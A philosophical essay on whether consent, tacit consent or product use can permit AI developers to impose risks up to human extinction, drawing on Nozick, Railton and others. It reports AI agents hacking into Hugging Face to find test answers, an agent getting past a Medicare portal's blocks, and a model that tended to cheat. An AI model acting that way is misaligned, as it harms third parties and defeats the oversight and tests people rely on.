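# Consent, tacit consent and acceptance of benefits as permission to impose AI risk

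## What a permission to impose AI risk would have to do

In moral and political philosophy, consent is the act by which one person permits another to do something that would otherwise wrong her. For example, a patient's consent permits a surgeon to make a cut that would otherwise be an assault. The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general AI systems at a given time) expose other people to risks ranging from a break-in on a company's servers to, on some estimates, the death of everyone. Almost none of the people exposed have agreed to this in words. Defenders of the work can argue that people agree in other ways, such as by using AI products, staying silent or accepting the benefits. Whether any of these amounts to consent depends on what consent has to accomplish.

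*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a passenger in the back of a taxi with her two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether they should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release a model called GPT-5. He thinks three differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. First, the passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. Second, the stakes are eight billion lives instead of four, though the model's possible benefits are also far greater than the driver's five minutes. Third, the driver asks his passengers, while Altman, Häggström writes, has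 asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people whose lives he may be risking. Whether the second difference calls for more restraint is debatable, since the benefits grow along with the stakes. The third doesn't depend on weighing risks against benefits, because the driver ought to ask before risking other people's lives even if the jump were a good bet.

The usual explanation of why he ought to ask appeals to rights. A person's rights protect an area of body, property and liberty, and an act that enters this area, such as punching her or walking into her house uninvited, is a boundary crossing. A risk imposition is an act that raises another person's chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. A driver who jumps and lands safely has imposed a risk on three passengers and injured none of them. It is harder to say whether he has also crossed their boundaries, and this question creates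 a problem for the American philosopher Robert Nozick's rules for boundary crossings.

Not every failure to ask violates a right. *The Scope of Consent*, a philosophical paper on what consent can permit, gives the example of a vacant seat on a train. Politeness requires a traveller to ask before sitting down next to a stranger, but the stranger may well have no right against it. If outsiders had only that sort of claim on AI developers, releasing a dangerous model without asking them would be impolite but would not violate their rights. Häggström's complaint is stronger, because it concerns people's lives. The same paper also distinguishes moral, social and legal norms. A company that is legally permitted to release a model may still lack the permission of the people it endangers.

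Consent removes the duties that other people have because of one's rights. Tom Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this permissive consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right. The driver has a duty to each passenger not to gamble with her life, and she can release him from it. Her release removes only her own complaint. The jump may still be stupid, and the crew of the ship below keep whatever complaints they had.

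### Permission and obligation

Suppose a passenger does say yes. The driver then has her permission, and he does not wrong her if he jumps. She takes on no obligation by consenting, such as to pay extra or defend him afterwards, and she can withdraw her consent at any point before the car leaves the road.

If the passenger had not agreed to the jump, she would still owe the driver the fare because she ordered the ride. But that obligation would not give him permission to jump.

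Consent that gives permission is easy to confuse in an argument with consent that creates an obligation, partly because the same word covers both. Dougherty's permissive consent frees the other party from a duty. When A. John Simmons (1998) sets out the conditions of "binding" consent in *Consent*, an earlier entry in the same encyclopedia, he has in mind agreements that put the consenting person under a duty of her own. An AI developer needs permissive consent, but much of the classic literature on tacit consent is about binding consent, because it set out to show that citizens owe obedience to the state.

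People who have profited from AI may owe something to those who build it, but that debt alone does not permit a developer to go on exposing them to danger. The argument also needs the premise that they must settle the debt by bearing risk, and that the developer may impose this risk without asking. That premise is strange, since a man who owes his neighbour a hundred dollars has not thereby allowed the neighbour to test fireworks in his kitchen.

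### Limited risks and catastrophic ones

Some of these risks have already reached outsiders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found an intruder in its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and had been looking for the answers to an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI later added that the models had also used an account on each of four other services.

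Hugging Face had no chance to decline a role in this test. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which a party that had agreed would be unlikely to do. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, soon thanked OpenAI for the collaboration after the intrusion. Such thanks may be a step towards forgiveness, but permission has to exist when the act takes place.

The second incident happened first but came to light later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told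 the government that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

Two features of the Australian case matter more to consent than the size of the loss. First, the people who ran the portal had refused. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent got around blocks that told it "no". Consent can't be inferred from silence here, because blocking access is how a website's operator refuses. Second, OpenAI was slow to tell the government. Its security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August but wrote to the government on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the break-in. During that time the Australian authorities could neither object nor protect themselves. To close this gap, the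 government will require AI companies to notify it at once when a model acts out of control, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports.

In both incidents, the victim can be identified, the loss can be assessed, and the company responsible still exists to pay. Full compensation, meaning payment that leaves a person no worse off than if the act had not been done, is at least conceivable. One could imagine a rule that lets developers impose such risks first and compensate victims later.

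No such rule could cover the other class of risk, that advanced AI escapes human control and kills most or all people, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. If anything permits people to impose that risk, it has to come beforehand.

According to Häggström, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent in 2023. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a 2026 opinion piece, still attributes the 25 percent figure to him. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20 percent probability that things turn out catastrophically. It also cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents thought that if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks, there would be at least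 a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Häggström's own estimate in 2025 was "double-digit percentages". These figures are informed guesses, several of them three years old, and nobody has measured the risk.

Many experts reject them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and one named the idea that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans. Another wrote: "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" The second reply, from early 2025, relies on a prediction about the limits of the methods of the time, while the first does not. If the first is right, developers need no permission for catastrophic risk, because there is hardly any to permit, though Hugging Face would still have its complaint.

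Some risks are surely too small to require permission. Häggström would not object if the taxi driver made a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of killing him, which is far less than the risk he takes whenever he crosses a street. He also discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses the name "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to name his, but says it is well below the risk he sees today. Both men treat the number as a matter of individual judgement. If it is, Aaronson seems able to accept a 2% risk only for himself, and his acceptance does not mean that a neighbour with a lower limit has accepted it too.

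### Three people and four tests

People stand in very different relations to AI, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for the next. Take three.

A subscriber pays a monthly fee for a chatbot. She has read the terms of service and the developer's safety reports, and she knows that Altman and Amodei signed a public statement in 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI. She finds the product useful and keeps paying.

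An office worker uses an AI assistant all day because his employer requires it and he believes he would lose his job if he refused. He may not like this. Truthdig cites a survey by the employer-review site Glassdoor in which the share of US employees with a favourable view of AI fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%.

A farmer uses no AI product at all. She has read no warnings, and no developer has ever tried to contact her.

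Four tests apply to any claim that one of the three has permitted a developer to put that person's life at risk: who consented, what they consented to, what they knew, and what chance they had to refuse. These tests follow from what consent has to do, and the taxi case shows how a claim can fail each one.

A permission waives only the rights of the person who gives it. If the passenger's brother consents, the driver may risk the brother's life, but the passenger keeps her own protection. She may authorise her brother to consent for her, but then someone has to show that she did. The person consenting must also be competent, which small children are not. Dougherty's entry raises this condition alongside freedom and information. Philosophers disagree about whether consent requires outward behaviour or only a state of mind, but on either view the passenger's consent has to be her own.

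The second test concerns the scope of consent, meaning the acts and risks that an agreement covers. Someone who agrees to cross one bridge has not thereby agreed to cross every bridge on the route. Häggström shows why this matters for AI. Suppose that someone accepts a 2% chance of catastrophe from one model, and that developers then treat 2% as acceptable for each later model as well. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* releases ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes one half at the thirty-fifth release. Accepting the 2% risk from one model does not amount to accepting this cumulative risk. Simmons adds a limit on what people can consent to, noting that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to let oneself be killed. This limit probably does not rule out consent to a *risk* of death, which patients routinely give before surgery.

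As for knowledge, *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between a risk, which a person decides to take, and a danger, which someone else's decision exposes them to. A sixteenth-century sailor who knows about pirates and decides to cross the Atlantic takes the risk of being captured by them. A sailor who has never heard of pirates does not take that risk, though he may still meet them. For a slave forced aboard, the pirates are a danger. The paper argues that, similarly, a practitioner who uses an AI system takes a risk, while the people affected by its decisions face a danger. To consent to AI risk, people would have to be in the position of the informed sailor. If the risk is extinction, knowing how a chatbot works, or that it makes mistakes, is far from enough. The technology critic Tristan Harris, quoted in Daily Maverick's *Crossed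 Wires*, claims that leaders of the top AI companies privately put the chance of extinction at 20%, and asks, "Do eight billion people know that that's what they believe?" The figure is second-hand, but his question is a good one even if the figure is wrong.

The last test is whether people can refuse. Simmons excludes consent obtained through coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage, and the office worker's case will depend on how broadly that list is read. Medicine is just as strict. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to the Nazi experiments on prisoners, calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*). A refusal must also be able to change what happens. If the driver is going to jump whatever the passengers answer, he is asking only as a courtesy, and their yes does not give him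 permission.

A claimed consent has to pass all four tests, since failing any one leaves the right intact. The subscriber looks like the developers' best candidate, because she is a competent adult who has read the warnings and signed up freely. But no company can confine a risk of extinction to the people who have accepted it. On the individual model of consent, even fully valid consent from her would leave the rights of the office worker and the farmer intact. Häggström concludes from difficulties of this kind that the medical model of informed consent fits such cases badly, and he asks for democratic consent instead.

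## Why Lockean rights theory needs consent to risk, and Railton's objection to it

Häggström's taxi driver ought to ask because the lives he would gamble with belong to his passengers. The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) built a political theory on this thought. He held that people have natural rights over their bodies and property even before any government exists. Philosophers call theories that start from these rights Lockean, and Nozick (1974) gave the best-known modern version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He pictures a line around each person, set by her rights, and asks what others must do before they may cross it. His first answer is "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings."

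Locke thought that nobody has a right to commit suicide, and therefore that nobody can permit another person to kill them. Nozick rejects this limit on consent. On his view, people may permit others to do anything to them, unless they have taken on an obligation to a third party not to allow it. The subscriber could therefore accept a 2% chance of death from AI, but only for herself.

### Why payment can't always replace permission

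A developer might prefer to pay for any damage afterwards instead of asking for consent first. Nozick considers this option and asks why a society should ever prohibit a boundary crossing rather than allow it if the crosser pays full compensation.

One reason to require consent, rather than only compensation afterwards, is that it affects how the gain is divided. Suppose a company would pay up to $1,000 to lay a cable across a farmer's field, and she would accept anything from $100 upwards. If they bargain, they will settle somewhere in between. If the company may lay the cable first and compensate her afterwards, it pays only $100 and keeps the entire $900 gain. Nozick sees no reason why whoever crosses a boundary should always get the whole gain. Negotiating with the farmer is also the best way to find out what her permission would have cost.

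Fear is another reason to prohibit some acts rather than allow them with compensation. Suppose a man hears that an acquaintance broke his arm, collected $2,000 in damages and thought it well worth the pain. Then a stranger tells the man that he may break his arm during the next month and will pay him $2,000 if he does. The man will spend the month afraid. Even if the stranger pays everyone whose arm he breaks, the people he frightened but didn't injure get nothing. Nozick concludes that a society may prohibit acts that people fear even when they expect full compensation. He accepts that not every boundary crossing causes such fear, and says he wouldn't be afraid of someone who might borrow his car and pay for the inconvenience. He adds that some injuries may be beyond compensation, and that people who cross a boundary can't be sure they will be able to pay what they owe.

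*Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (Sobel 2012) weakens the argument from fear by pointing out that libertarians recognise no right to be rescued. A person who might fall down a well may reasonably fear that passers-by will leave her there, yet libertarians don't think her fear entitles anyone to force them to help. If her fear doesn't make it wrong to leave her there, it is hard to see how fear could make an otherwise permissible boundary crossing wrong. By the same reasoning, public fear of AI would not by itself show that developers violate anyone's rights.

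The point hardly matters for extinction. As Sobel notes, a rule that permits crossings only with compensation forbids any crossing for which nobody could provide the required compensation. The point matters more for a stolen dataset, which is closer to the borrowed car.

### Whether eight billion people are too many to ask

Nozick also asks why a society shouldn't prohibit every crossing to which the victim hasn't agreed in advance. One reason he gives is that nobody could feel secure under a system that punished every accident. Another is that getting consent beforehand may be impossible or prohibitively expensive. The victim may be spending six months in silence at a monastery, or the crosser may know that his act will affect somebody but be able to find out whom only by surveying the whole population. In such cases, Nozick is willing to consider allowing people to cross first and compensate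 the victim afterwards.

A developer could argue that the world's population fits this description. Suppose it cost $10 to reach one person, explain the risk in her language and record her answer. Asking eight billion people would then cost $80 billion, and many of them are infants who could not answer. Nozick sees no sharp difference between the impossible and the very costly, and asks which it would be if identifying a victim used up the entire national product of the United States.

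This argument is not enough to justify the developer in imposing the risk. In Nozick's scheme, the difficulty of asking people is necessary for crossing their boundaries without consent, but not sufficient. The act must also be one that people wouldn't fear if they knew they would be compensated, and somebody must be able to compensate them afterwards. Nozick adds that efficiency alone doesn't justify crossings for marginal benefits. A model that might kill everyone fails the requirement that somebody be able to pay afterwards, however expensive it would be to survey everyone.

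Nozick also adds a qualification in parentheses that matters more here than the cost of any survey. The factor that prevents consent must be something "other than the victim's refusing to agree". His examples are all of people whom the crosser can't find or reach. But Häggström has in effect refused in print, and a developer can learn his answer by reading his paper. The developer can't reclassify this refusal as a high cost of negotiation, because Nozick leaves the price to the parties, and a person who would agree only for a billion dollars has refused every lower offer.

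The excuse for not getting consent is stronger for the smaller incidents of 2026. Before its test, OpenAI could not have known that its models would break into Hugging Face rather than some other company, and getting permission from everyone who runs a server would have been far too expensive. If the break-in was an accident, Nozick's theory suggests that OpenAI should compensate Hugging Face. The Medicare portal is a harder case because the agent went around blocks that the portal's operators had put up. Whether OpenAI thereby crossed a boundary after being refused consent depends on whether a company is as responsible for its agents' actions as it is for its staff's.

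Sobel doubts that the difficulty of asking for consent should matter at all. He argues that if crossing someone's boundary without consent infringes a right, then the difficulty of asking doesn't make it permissible, short of a catastrophe. If it infringes no right as long as whoever crosses it compensates the person, then it is just as permissible when asking is easy. He thinks Nozick has slipped from a theory of rights into something closer to cost-benefit analysis. On Sobel's reading, AI developers can't justify imposing risk without consent by pointing to the number of people they would have to ask.

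The exception for catastrophes may give developers a justification for imposing risk without consent. Sobel notes that Nozick left open whether rights may give way to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". Aaronson's hope that AI might avert other dangers would fit this exception. A developer who relied on it would have to show that such a catastrophe was coming, that frontier AI would avert it, and that nothing safer would. The developer would then be citing an emergency as a reason to act without people's consent.

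### How small a risk needs no consent

Breaking someone's window certainly crosses a boundary, while juggling next to it only might. Nozick admits that acts that might cross a boundary "pose serious problems for a natural-rights position". If a harm violates someone's rights, how low must its probability be for imposing the risk of it not to violate them?

Nozick considers a rule that uses expected harm, the probability *p* of a harm multiplied by its size *H*. An act would violate a person's rights if *p* × *H* reached some value *V*, the same for all acts. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so *V* can be no higher than the harm of losing a penny. If a woman values her life at $10 million, which is a billion pennies, then any act with at least a one-in-a-billion chance of killing her violates her rights. Driving past her house probably carries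 that much risk. The tradition also forbids stealing a pin and sets no minimum for harms that are certain, so *V* could be arbitrarily close to zero. Nozick finds it "difficult to imagine a principled way" for the tradition to draw the line. In a footnote he suggests that a better theory might draw it using considerations other than probability, but he knows of none that does so satisfactorily.

His theory therefore gives no way to determine at what point between Häggström's 10⁻³⁰ and Aaronson's 2% a developer starts to need consent. This uncertainty helps developers only with risks near the threshold, because risks far above it still clearly require consent.

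Nozick then sets out what a society could do about a risky act:

- It could prohibit the act and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm results.
- It could permit the act if the person responsible compensates those whose boundaries the act turns out to cross.
- It could permit the act if the person responsible compensates everyone exposed to the risk, hurt or not.

Paying only the injured parties is by far the easiest option to administer, and it suits a break-in. OpenAI would owe compensation to Hugging Face and perhaps to the four other services whose accounts its models used.

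Death is harder to compensate, since the dead can't collect. Nozick suggests that people could get some money while alive by selling the right to their posthumous compensation to a firm that buys many such rights. This market would collapse for extinction, because no firm would be left to collect, so the rights would be worthless.

The remaining option is to pay everyone exposed before the release. If each person asked $10,000 for bearing a 2% risk of death, paying all eight billion people would cost $80 trillion. Some people would refuse any sum, and nobody could fully compensate them, because the victim's own preferences determine what counts as full compensation. Prohibition is therefore the only option on Nozick's list that a society could carry out for a risk of this kind.

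Nozick thinks that people who forbid an epileptic to drive must compensate him for the disadvantage, because nearly everyone drives and he can hardly manage without it. They owe nothing to a manufacturer whom they forbid to use an unusually dangerous process if he has other ways of earning a living. A frontier AI company looks more like the manufacturer, which suggests that a society that stopped it would owe it nothing. But Nozick concedes that the result depends on how one classifies activities, and an AI company might describe its work as "writing software", which many people do.

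### The objection that Lockean rights forbid too much and too little

The difficulty over thresholds is part of a larger problem. Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that Lockean theories may be unable to strike the right balance between restricting and permitting pollution and risk. His examples are about pollution, and the applications to AI below are not his.

Railton argues that Lockean principles support government restrictions on business, which Lockeans have traditionally opposed. Smoke and chemicals cross property lines just as trespassers do. Badhwar (2018), in *Are Self-Ownership Rights Paralyzing?*, quotes his example of a man who sprays his lettuce with an insecticide that drifts next door, where the neighbour breathes it in and develops a nervous disorder. Railton holds that, on a Lockean view, the gardener has wrongfully crossed a boundary even if he neither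 intended the illness nor could have foreseen it. In a companion essay, *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, Sobel extends the point to trivial harms. If ash from a fire carries a small risk of irritating somebody's skin, then on the Lockean view the fire needs the unanimous consent of everyone it might affect. A single neighbour could forbid the fire, and could forbid much of industry and transport for the same reason.

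Lockeans can avoid this problem by counting only actual damage as a crossing, but then the theory permits too much. Railton points to unwanted risks that never lead to damage. If someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and the chamber is empty, he has treated her life as his to risk, but her body and property are untouched. Under a theory that counts only damage, he has not violated her rights. Railton thinks this should especially trouble those who see Lockean rights as an expression of the Kantian idea of respect for persons, on which nobody may treat another as a mere means to his own ends.

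Applied to AI, the strict reading requires a developer to get consent for the hum of a data centre as well as for the risk of extinction. It also forbids a farmer to burn stubble without consent. On the reading that counts only damage, a company may release a model with a 25% chance of killing everyone. The company wrongs nobody unless the model does kill everyone, in which case it has violated everyone's rights but nobody is left to hold it to account.

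Railton considers various modifications and finds that they generally raise more problems than they solve. One is Nozick's idea that people may cross someone's rights if they compensate the victim. Sobel tests it with a man like Howard Hughes, who is so rich and so afraid of contamination that no payment would reconcile him to slightly dirtier air. Since compensation has to satisfy the victim by his own standards, this one man can still stop the factories. Sobel credits Railton with essentially the same point. Sobel adds that a billion people might each accept a small sum for a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a pollutant, but if the polluter has to pay for actual damage instead, no sum will satisfy the person whom the pollutant kills.

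Another modification would treat ordinary risks as an exchange in which everyone may impose them because everyone bears them. Sobel reports Railton's reply that people impose very unequal risks on each other. The inequality would be extreme with AI, since a frontier model might endanger the farmer far more than anything she does endangers its developer.

One could also count fear as a harm in its own right, and Sobel takes Railton to lean towards this view. The sleeping stranger would then have a complaint if she woke up and saw the gun, but not if she slept through it. The farmer, who has never heard that AI might kill her, would have no complaint either. The subscriber has read the safety reports and may well be afraid, so protection that depends on fear would cover her but leave out the farmer, who knows least about the risk.

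Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, writing after Railton, suggested exempting very small probabilities from the right. Sobel objects that a government could then hold a lottery for people's organs without infringing anyone's rights, provided that each person's chance of losing a kidney was low enough. He also finds it implausible that a tiny extra risk could turn something perfectly innocent into a full violation just by taking the total over the threshold. Many acts that each stay below the threshold can also add up to a high risk. Under such a rule, a developer could divide a 2% risk of catastrophe among a thousand small updates, each with a risk of about 0.002%, without asking permission for any of them.

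Railton's conclusion goes beyond any of these repairs. In a passage that Sobel quotes, he points to the "inaptness" of picturing people who are connected through a shared environment as separated by "propertylike boundaries". If he is right, knowing where the farmer's boundary runs is not enough to determine what a developer owes her.

### Replies that narrow the right

Some Lockeans answer that Railton has made rights stricter than any sensible Lockean would. Badhwar asks how the gardener could have an obligation not to do something he has no idea he is doing. If the wind blows her into someone's house, she says, she isn't guilty of a home invasion. In her view, a person violates rights only by an intrusion he intends or could have foreseen and avoided. Sobel disagrees, because people may defend themselves against a harm even when the person causing it can't foresee it, which suggests to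 him that their rights are at stake. Badhwar replies that people may also defend themselves against tornadoes, which violate nobody's rights.

Badhwar has the stronger argument on the narrow point about self-defence, but her reply does little to help AI developers. Altman and Amodei have both warned of extinction, so neither can call that risk unforeseeable. The Hugging Face break-in is a less clear case. Perhaps nobody intended it, but a company that tests how well its models hack can foresee that they might hack something, so the remaining question is whether the company took enough care.

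Badhwar also draws on the philosopher Eric Mack's essay "Elbow-Room for Rights", which deals with intrusions that people do foresee. Mack argues that rights exist so that people can live as they choose, and that nobody could do so if every passing smell or noise violated somebody's rights. A sensible account of rights therefore won't count harmless or negligible intrusions as boundary crossings when people can't exercise their own rights without them. He takes his examples from the English case of Bamford v. Turnley (1862), where the court allowed neighbours to burn leaves and empty cesspools if they did so "conveniently". The same acts are wrong if the neighbour does them out of malice. Badhwar adds that new technology and scientific knowledge can turn what once looked like an annoyance into a harm.

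This covers the data centre's hum and the farmer's stubble, but not a break-in that exposes credentials, and plainly not extinction. The difficult case for Mack is a negligible chance of a serious harm, such as a one-in-ten-million chance of death. Ordinary driving imposes risks like that, and people could hardly live without such activities, but it is much less obvious that they could not live without the next frontier model.

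*Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, by the economist Murray Rothbard (1982), starts from the premise that law is the social embodiment of violence, which makes it natural to demand a good reason before using it. According to Badhwar, Rothbard argues that an activity not known to cause harm violates no rights, even if someone later proves that it was harmful all along. Society may not outlaw the activity until it has that proof, and in the meantime the people exposed bear the burden of the uncertainty. But in an earlier article that Sobel quotes, Rothbard wanted courts to forbid anyone from injecting pollutants into the air.

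On Rothbard's rule Hugging Face has a good claim, because the intrusion happened and OpenAI has admitted it. But a developer could answer a claim about extinction risk by saying that nobody has proved anything, since the published probabilities are only guesses. A defender of the rule might reply that a well-established *chance* of harm is enough, but he would then need the probability threshold that Nozick could not find. The rule is most reasonable when harm to early victims provides evidence that protects people later, as it might with an insecticide, but extinction would leave nobody to protect.

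### A right against risk that can give way

All these replies are attempts to find a boundary that exempts trivial risks. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, does without one, claiming that people have a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them, however small. McCarthy notes that Samuel Scheffler, whose chapter "The Role of Consent in the Legitimation of Risky Activities" appeared in the same volume as Railton's, finds it unclear whether people have such a right. The claim sounds like the paralysing view again, since it implies that a drive in the country infringes somebody's rights.

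It isn't paralysing, because McCarthy denies that rights are absolute. Suppose a man will die without a small amount of a drug, and his neighbour, who is away on holiday, has plenty. He may take what he needs, but he must compensate her afterwards, which is a sign that he infringed her right even though he acted permissibly. Following the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, McCarthy proposes that one may infringe a right without consent if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it.

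He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm, a 1% chance of a hundred-unit harm and the certainty of a one-unit harm are equal burdens. The greater the burden, the stronger the justification it needs. Ordinary driving burdens each bystander so little that its everyday benefits justify it. Speeding needs a stronger reason, such as a critically injured passenger. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent is so grave that in normal circumstances no amount of good would justify it.

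McCarthy defends the view that even minute risks infringe a right with an example in which Smith wants to save the cost of disposing of a noxious chemical safely. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour Bloggs bears a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people each bear a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. If only risks at least as high as Bloggs's counted, Smith would infringe a right by using the pond but not by using the river, although the expected number of deaths is 0.00001 for the pond and 1 for the river. McCarthy thinks that the small claims of the million people add up to a strong one. He concedes that philosophers understand this kind of addition poorly, and Railton had suggested that such cases are difficult for any theory of rights.

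An AI model that exposed each of eight billion people to a one-in-ten-million risk of death, a hundredth of Bloggs's risk, would cause 800 expected deaths. At Aaronson's figure of 2%, each person would bear 2,000 times Bloggs's risk, and the expected toll would be 160 million deaths.

On McCarthy's theory, a developer may impose a small risk without consent if the benefits are large enough. He need not obtain consent, but he should still seek it unless doing so would be unduly onerous. McCarthy thinks it often is when an act imposes very small risks on very many people. So a developer may be excused from asking because so many people are affected, but only after he has shown that the benefits justify the risk.

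Under this theory, a defender of AI and his critics would disagree mainly about whether any benefit could justify a 2% risk of killing everyone. The critic will compare the risk to the radiation. The defender will reply that AI might cure diseases that now kill millions. McCarthy suggests that some person may have to gain more than any one person stands to lose, and a dying patient whom AI gave an even chance of survival would meet that condition. Nozick would not count such gains short of a catastrophe, because a developer violates nobody's rights by failing to invent a cure. McCarthy does count them, though he gives no exact figure for how much good is enough. But even if the defender wins this argument, he has shown only that developers may act without permission, not that the farmer gave it.

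McCarthy also has a practical argument for paying only those who come to harm. If a person runs a one-in-ten risk of losing $100, someone can compensate her with $10 now or with a promise of $100 if the loss occurs. For a one-in-ten-thousand risk, paying in advance takes ten thousand payments for every one that the promise requires. The promise also works without anyone knowing the probability, which McCarthy calls "a truly delightful feature". Such a promise would suit AI break-ins, whose probability nobody can state. But a developer couldn't keep it after extinction, so he would have to pay in advance, and he would need to know the probability of extinction, which experts dispute, to set the amount.

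Railton's objection does not justify dropping the consent requirement and letting AI developers proceed. The objection is that a strict requirement would forbid campfires, but also that a theory that ignores risks until they do damage would give the sleeping stranger no complaint. Mack and McCarthy show that one can let people light fires without letting them play Russian roulette. Neither provides a way to treat a substantial, unjustified risk of death as permissible when the person exposed has not agreed to it.

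People might still agree to a risk without signing anything. Sobel points out that Nozick firmly rejected such tacit consent. But *Imposed Risk Controversies*, an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, excludes from imposed risks the dangers that customers and employees meet on a site, and judges these by the agreements and understandings from which they arose. The farmer has no agreement with an AI company. The subscriber is a customer and the office worker is an employee, so what they have agreed to depends on the terms on which they use AI.

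## Whether using AI products is agreeing to AI risk

Anyone who opens a ChatGPT account has to accept a contract first. That click is express consent, meaning agreement given in words or by a recognised sign, and it is the closest thing AI companies have to written permission from the public. In a 2024 article for Vox, the journalist Sigal Samuel discusses the claim that it is permission enough, which she sums up as "our use is our consent". She attributes the claim only to "some" people. Its defenders could set it out in four premises:

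- People took up AI chatbots of their own accord. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch.
- The heads of leading AI companies have warned in public that AI could cause human extinction.
- The companies openly use their customers' money, and often their conversations, to build more capable systems.
- Someone who freely pays for an activity, knows its risks and could stop paying at any time has agreed to those risks.

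If all four were true, informed customers would have agreed to the risks of frontier AI, and Truthdig would be wrong to complain, at least on their behalf, that the companies released AI "without our permission or consent". The first three are close enough to the truth, but the fourth is false. Suppose a man buys bread every morning from a baker he knows is saving up to keep a tiger in the yard, though he could buy it elsewhere. He has agreed to pay for the bread, and the baker can't treat that as consent to the tiger.

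Samuel makes three replies of her own. First, she argues that much of the public doesn't know about AI's downsides, such as the energy use that has led Google and Microsoft to back away from their climate pledges. Second, people use some technologies they would rather avoid, as she does with the social network X because it is expected in her profession. Third, even if using a particular AI system counts as consenting to it, that isn't consent to the larger project of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a general-purpose reasoning machine that surpasses humans.

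The first two replies don't apply to the subscriber, who has read the safety reports and likes the product. The third does, although Samuel's distinction is awkward. She contrasts AGI with narrow AI, which developers build for a single task such as translation, and a chatbot in 2026 is hardly narrow. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, describes OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Sol, a model almost as advanced as GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had just called off Astra's debut because the model too often departed from its instructions and tended to cheat. Customers therefore already use systems that are almost as capable as the most advanced ones.

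It is better to separate the risks of a customer's own use from the risks a developer creates by building and running AI systems, whoever uses them. For example, OpenAI built and tested GPT-6.1 Astra before deciding not to release it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were OpenAI's own, and no customer had sent them there.

### What makes a click count as consent

*When Consent Doesn't Work* (Hyams 2011) treats consent as an act that changes people's rights. The person consenting has to know that her act counts as consent, and to what, unless her ignorance is due to her own negligence. The baker's customer doesn't meet this condition, because nobody told him that buying a loaf would count as accepting the tiger, and no custom makes it count.

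Even when someone knows what she is agreeing to, her consent can be invalid because she lacks alternatives, information or competence. If a man pushes you into a hole and then asks a million pounds for a rope, your promise to pay doesn't seem binding. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is valid when someone has no good alternative but nobody is to blame for that.

To illustrate a lack of information, Hyams imagines a company that sells farmers a strain of maize without telling them that it will ruin their land within five years. The company has not lied, and he asks whether its omission is enough to invalidate the sale. The competence that consent requires also seems to rise with the stakes. A little girl can consent to buying a chocolate mouse, but a surgeon who wants to operate on her would need her parents' consent as well as her own.

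Hyams thinks that protecting people from their own bad decisions explains the limit on competence but not the other two limits. The man in the hole may be right that the rope is worth a million pounds, but his agreement is still defective because the seller got it by violating his rights. Similarly, even if AI is such a good bargain that customers would be foolish to refuse it, as developers might argue, that doesn't make up for a defect in how the developers obtained their agreement.

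### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are contracts with individual customers. OpenAI has separate terms for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Both companies say their limits on liability apply only as far as the law allows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 8 October 2025 |
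| Risk the user accepts | Any use of the chatbot's output | Any use of the service, its output or actions it takes for the user |
| Most the company will pay | $100 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or the past six months' fees, whichever is greater |
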